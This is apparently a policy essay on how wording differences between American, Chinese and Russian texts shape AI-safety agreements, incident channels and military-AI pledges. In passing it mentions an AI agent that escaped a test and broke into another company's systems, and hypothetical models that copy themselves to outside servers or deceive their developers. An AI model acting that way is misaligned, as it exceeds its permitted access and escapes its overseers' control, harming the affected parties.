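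The US and China held no more official talks on AI risks for two years after Geneva. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, but their governments described it differently. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. China's ambassador in Washington had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

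After Xi visited Washington in September, each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in English.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
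| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's list did not include this agreement. A literal Chinese translation would be 超级智能, which is the title of Bostrom's book. Chinese readers understand the term as a machine far more capable than people, so there would be no incidents to report through a 超级智能 channel until such a machine existed.

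The difference in terms could change the channel's scope, but it is unlikely to mislead the negotiators because they know about Trump's preference. Officials who inherit the American text years later are more likely to be misled. They might reasonably conclude that "SI incidents" excludes a data leak from an ordinary chatbot.

"Incident" could cause more trouble, because neither list defines it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An English-speaking official could call this a safety incident, since nobody intended it, or a security incident, since the agent broke into another company's computers. A Chinese official could write 安全事件 for either. That makes the event easier to report, but the American who receives the message still has to decide whether to call AI engineers or the cyber-defence agency.

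### The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint", which suggests a minimum level of safety but not necessarily a shared system. In China's account, according to Thorbecke, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

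The Chinese phrase is weak evidence of a new agreement, because Xi had already used it in a speech in Shanghai in July. In 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, complained that American talk of "guardrails" for the US-China relationship meant that China should not respond when attacked. Chinese officials therefore have political reasons to avoid the word, even if they understand it. Chinese technical standards also use the word more narrowly, for limits on a single model.

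Bessent announced a further agreement, on military AI, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No major military operation should be launched without a human involved.

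If a commander ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the attack would break the rule about "any military decisions", because the drones would decide whom to strike without a human. It would comply with the rule about launching an operation, because a human launched it. The rule about "major military actions" could allow or forbid it, depending on whether each strike counts as a separate action. "Involved" is also a weak word, since a person who only watches a screen is involved in some sense.

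*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. Without a written text, translators have no wording to compare, and neither government can show that the other has broken the agreement.

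So far, the public texts commit the two countries to little more than further talks, a communication channel for incidents and a general principle about nuclear weapons, so differences in wording change few duties. They would change more if the channel came with rules on what each side must report and how quickly.

### Interests and mistrust

A simpler explanation for the slow progress is that the two countries want different things and don't trust each other. Xiao Qian of CISS has taken part in the track-two dialogue from the start and helped create its glossaries, but *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes the main obstacles as "less technical than political". Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips three days before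 the Shenzhen meeting.

Some disagreements arise even though both sides understand the terms. Both sides know what a pause in AI development is, but in September 2026 Bessent rejected one because "the Chinese won't pause". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a policy disagreement that better translation could not settle.

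Other disputes over definitions are really about policy. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, discusses Chinese state television's condition for the talks that the two sides separate a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The think tank suggests agreeing on a narrow definition and expanding it later, but concedes that a government can always find a way to refuse one. The United States justifies its chip restrictions on security grounds and would lose that justification if it accepted a definition that excluded them, so the dispute over the phrase is largely about chips.

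Mistrust can also make unclear wording more dangerous. Xiao warns that one country could mistake the other's faulty AI system for a deliberate attack, with little time to check. Friendly governments would probably ask what an ambiguous message meant, while hostile ones might assume the worst. Wording and conflicting interests can therefore both explain why agreement is difficult, but the evidence is stronger for interests. Experts kept publishing definitions throughout the two-year gap in official talks, and this didn't make the governments resume them any sooner.

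### The uses of vague wording

Diplomats often choose vague words because precise ones would prevent agreement. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". China and the U.S. both announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but the U.S. presented it as a set of practical deals and China presented it as a doctrine.

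The United States and China have lived with a much more serious difference in wording since 1979. In the English text of the communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认, which usually means "recognises". American officials noticed the difference and said they were bound only by the English text. Neither side had to give up its position, and the relationship lasted.

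This is a strong case for vagueness in a statement of principle. It applies less well to an emergency channel, because the two governments have had decades to argue about Taiwan but might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's strange behaviour was an attack. Vague wording also postpones disagreements rather than resolving them. The phrase "human control" may be enough for a summit statement, but an engineer designing a weapon has to know whether a person must approve each strike.

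### Definitions as a form of power

Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS who joined the terminology group in 2023, thinks the search for one definition is a mistake. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) argues that whoever defines AI risk gains power over the response. An emphasis on "existential risks" from the most advanced models makes American companies essential partners in controlling them. Europe's emphasis on "trustworthy AI" uses its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong thinks people now often choose a form of governance first and then define the problem to suit it.

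Cai Cuihong of Fudan University raises a similar concern. Cai supports exchanges on incidents and red-teaming but says that China would not accept risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". A Chinese negotiator might therefore reject even an accurate definition of loss of control if the US had written it alone.

Dong is right that definitions benefit some countries and disadvantage others, but a definition can still be correct when it benefits someone. A model that explains how to spread a deadly virus is dangerous whichever country benefits from a rule against it. Dong partly accepts this, insisting that solid research and practical safeguards remain necessary. Dong's description of the United States was also out of date by September 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues had already observed that the Trump administration avoided the word "safety", and had quoted Vice President JD Vance dismissing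 "hand-wringing" about it.

Dong would let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another, without a single agreement above them. This approach suits matters that each country can handle on its own, such as labels on AI-generated images. It is less suitable for an escaped AI agent, because countries that share a network need to agree at least on whom to contact.

### Russia's place

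Russia takes little part in the main international discussions of AI safety. China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but Russia did not attend. Thirty countries, including China and Ukraine, nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Russia was not among them. The report has a Russian summary only because Russian is a UN language. The Netherlands also left Russia out of its 2023 summit on military AI because of the invasion of Ukraine.

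Russia let the UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI pass without a vote, but in December 2024 it and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Russian diplomats prefer to discuss autonomous weapons in an older UN forum that works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. This disagreement is about institutions, and a better translation of the resolution would not have changed it.

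Russia has more influence in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes China, India and Brazil. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance that gave the United Nations the central role. Russia also deals with China directly. In a joint statement of May 2024, Presidents Putin and Xi agreed to hold regular consultations on AI, and Russia welcomed China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*. At the start of 2025 Putin told the government and Sber to expand AI research with China, and a Sber executive announced plans for joint projects a few weeks later. These projects were only planned, but researchers such as Kotenko and Li Wei had already begun to publish together.

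Russian and Chinese officials can translate безопасность as 安全 without deciding between safety and security. This makes joint statements easier to write, but can leave both sides unsure which one they have promised to improve. The two countries have sometimes been more specific. A 2009 agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which both belong, defines its terms in one annex and lists threats to "information security" in another. The threats include information that harms another country's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment. Russia and China therefore share a broad idea of security as well as a broad word for it. Many Western governments reject that idea because they see it as a justification for censorship.

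In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (2025), Pomozova and Litvak, who both work at Moscow universities, find nearly the same principles, including safety, transparency and human oversight, in American, European, Chinese and Russian documents. But they argue that "textually indistinguishable wordings" often hide different goals. In their view, states compete through such texts to set the standards that others will follow. For example, they interpret a 2022 Chinese position paper on AI ethics as a bid for leadership.

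According to this argument, even a perfect translation could mislead, because two governments might use the same word with the same dictionary meaning and still intend different policies. The Chinese and Russian rules that require AI to respect official values support this, since each could fit under a heading such as "ethics" in an English document.

Pomozova and Litvak call Russia's ethical regulation of AI "unimpressive" and say that it mostly reacts to what others have done. They recommend "ethical coalitions" of countries with similar values, in which Russia could play a larger part than its technology alone would allow. They also claim that wariness of ideology could give Russia an advantage. This is hard to reconcile with their approving mention of Putin's view that traditional culture should guide technology, which is itself ideological.

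They also write that no binding treaties on AI exist and that nobody is negotiating any, but the Council of Europe had opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Russia, which the organisation expelled in 2022, did not take part in the final negotiations.

### Two earlier attempts to agree on terms

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. China led the work, which took several years and produced agreed definitions of more than 200 terms. Work continued after this first edition. Xiao cites the glossary as a model for the talks on AI, but dates it to 2022, after ten years of difficult discussion.

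The glossary showed that rivals could agree on technical terms in several languages, including Chinese and Russian. It did not reduce any country's arsenal. Many governments without nuclear weapons considered it a poor substitute for disarmament, and the 2015 conference to review the treaty ended without an agreed final document. Existing treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency had also already defined many of the terms, an advantage that AI negotiators lack.

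American and Russian experts tried something similar for cyberspace. The EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and an institute at Moscow State University agreed on 20 terms in 2011 and published another 20 in 2014, in English and Russian. Americans mostly discussed "cybersecurity", the protection of computers and networks, while Russians preferred "information security", which could also include protection from hostile ideas. The experts began with cyberspace, treating it as one part of a wider information space, so neither side had to abandon its concept.

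In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on an emergency channel for cyber incidents. Their statement avoided both sides' preferred terms by referring to threats "to or in the use of" information and communications technologies, a phrase that covers both damaged networks and harmful content. No evidence shows that the experts' glossary made this agreement possible, but both texts used wording that each side could accept.

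Political conflict ended the cooperation. The United States suspended the working group on cyber issues in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the emergency channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia presumably understood the warning, so the terms had worked, but that did not make it cooperate. An AI incident channel could likewise be used to send a clear message to a government that may ignore it.

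### Parallel glossaries

By June 2026 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held 14 rounds of talks, and each had issued three reports on terminology. Their separate definitions make it harder for negotiators to overlook a difference.

Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, says that early on each team wrote down how it thought AI systems could fail. He says this weakened the argument that safeguards were pointless because the other side didn't understand the technology. Definitions alone would not have shown that understanding as clearly, since people can define a term correctly without knowing what can go wrong.

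Andrew Forrest credits the first glossary with helping to bring about the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons, but his foundation funds the dialogue, so he has an interest in the project's success. The American glossary appeared less than three months before the Lima meeting, which is only weak evidence that it contributed. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so the American side didn't need a glossary to reach that position.

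The glossaries' main weakness is that no government has to use them. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue in which officials would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information, set procedures for notification and review incidents afterwards. They model it on a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. Those discussions also show the limits of regular meetings, because China cancelled them in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024.

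### Drafting in both languages

Negotiators could also write the Chinese and English texts together, instead of translating a finished draft. This could help them find conflicts in meaning before anyone signs, rather than during a later dispute. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, texts in different languages normally have equal authority, and lawyers presume that their terms mean the same thing. If the texts conflict and the usual methods of interpretation don't help, lawyers choose the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose.

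Joint drafting would probably have caught the mismatch in the Chinese glossary entry on loss of control, where one sentence is a recommendation in Chinese and a legal duty in English. It would also encourage drafters to replace difficult nouns with wording that is longer and less elegant but harder to misread. For example, instead of arguing over 安全, they could name accidents and attackers, as the UN resolution does in one sentence.

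This method can't help if the parties want the ambiguity, as with the 1979 communiqué. It also takes time and specialists who know both languages and the technology. An agreement that included Russia would need a third text, and its drafters would have to choose between безопасность and защищённость.

### Defining duties by measurable tests

A duty that depends on a measurement is easier to translate than one that depends on an abstract noun. Biden's executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if developers trained them mainly on biological data, and those numbers mean the same in every language. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist in the dialogue, makes a similar point about cyberspace, where governments agreed on norms of responsible behaviour but could not easily verify whether anyone followed them. Lu thinks AI safety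 offers better prospects because more of it is technical.

The difference is clear in two possible rules for the incident channel:

| Rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Each side shall promptly report serious cases of loss of control. |
| Measurable | Each side shall report within 24 hours if an AI system runs on an outside computer without its owner's permission. |

The measurable rule covers the model that copies itself to another server and excludes the faulty hospital system, regardless of the glossary. A translator can render the rule without using 安全 or 失控. But it misses a model that deceives its developers without leaving their computers. The limits on computing power may also miss a dangerous model once developers learn to train it with fewer operations. Measurable rules work best for events that are easy to detect, and they need regular revision as the technology changes.

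Clear numerical limits don't settle disputes about facts. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States later accused Russia of building one that could fly further than 500 kilometres, while Russia said its maximum range was 480. Both sides understood the limit but disagreed about how far the missile could fly, and the treaty ended in 2019. An AI agreement with equally clear numbers would still need inspectors, shared records or some other way to check compliance.
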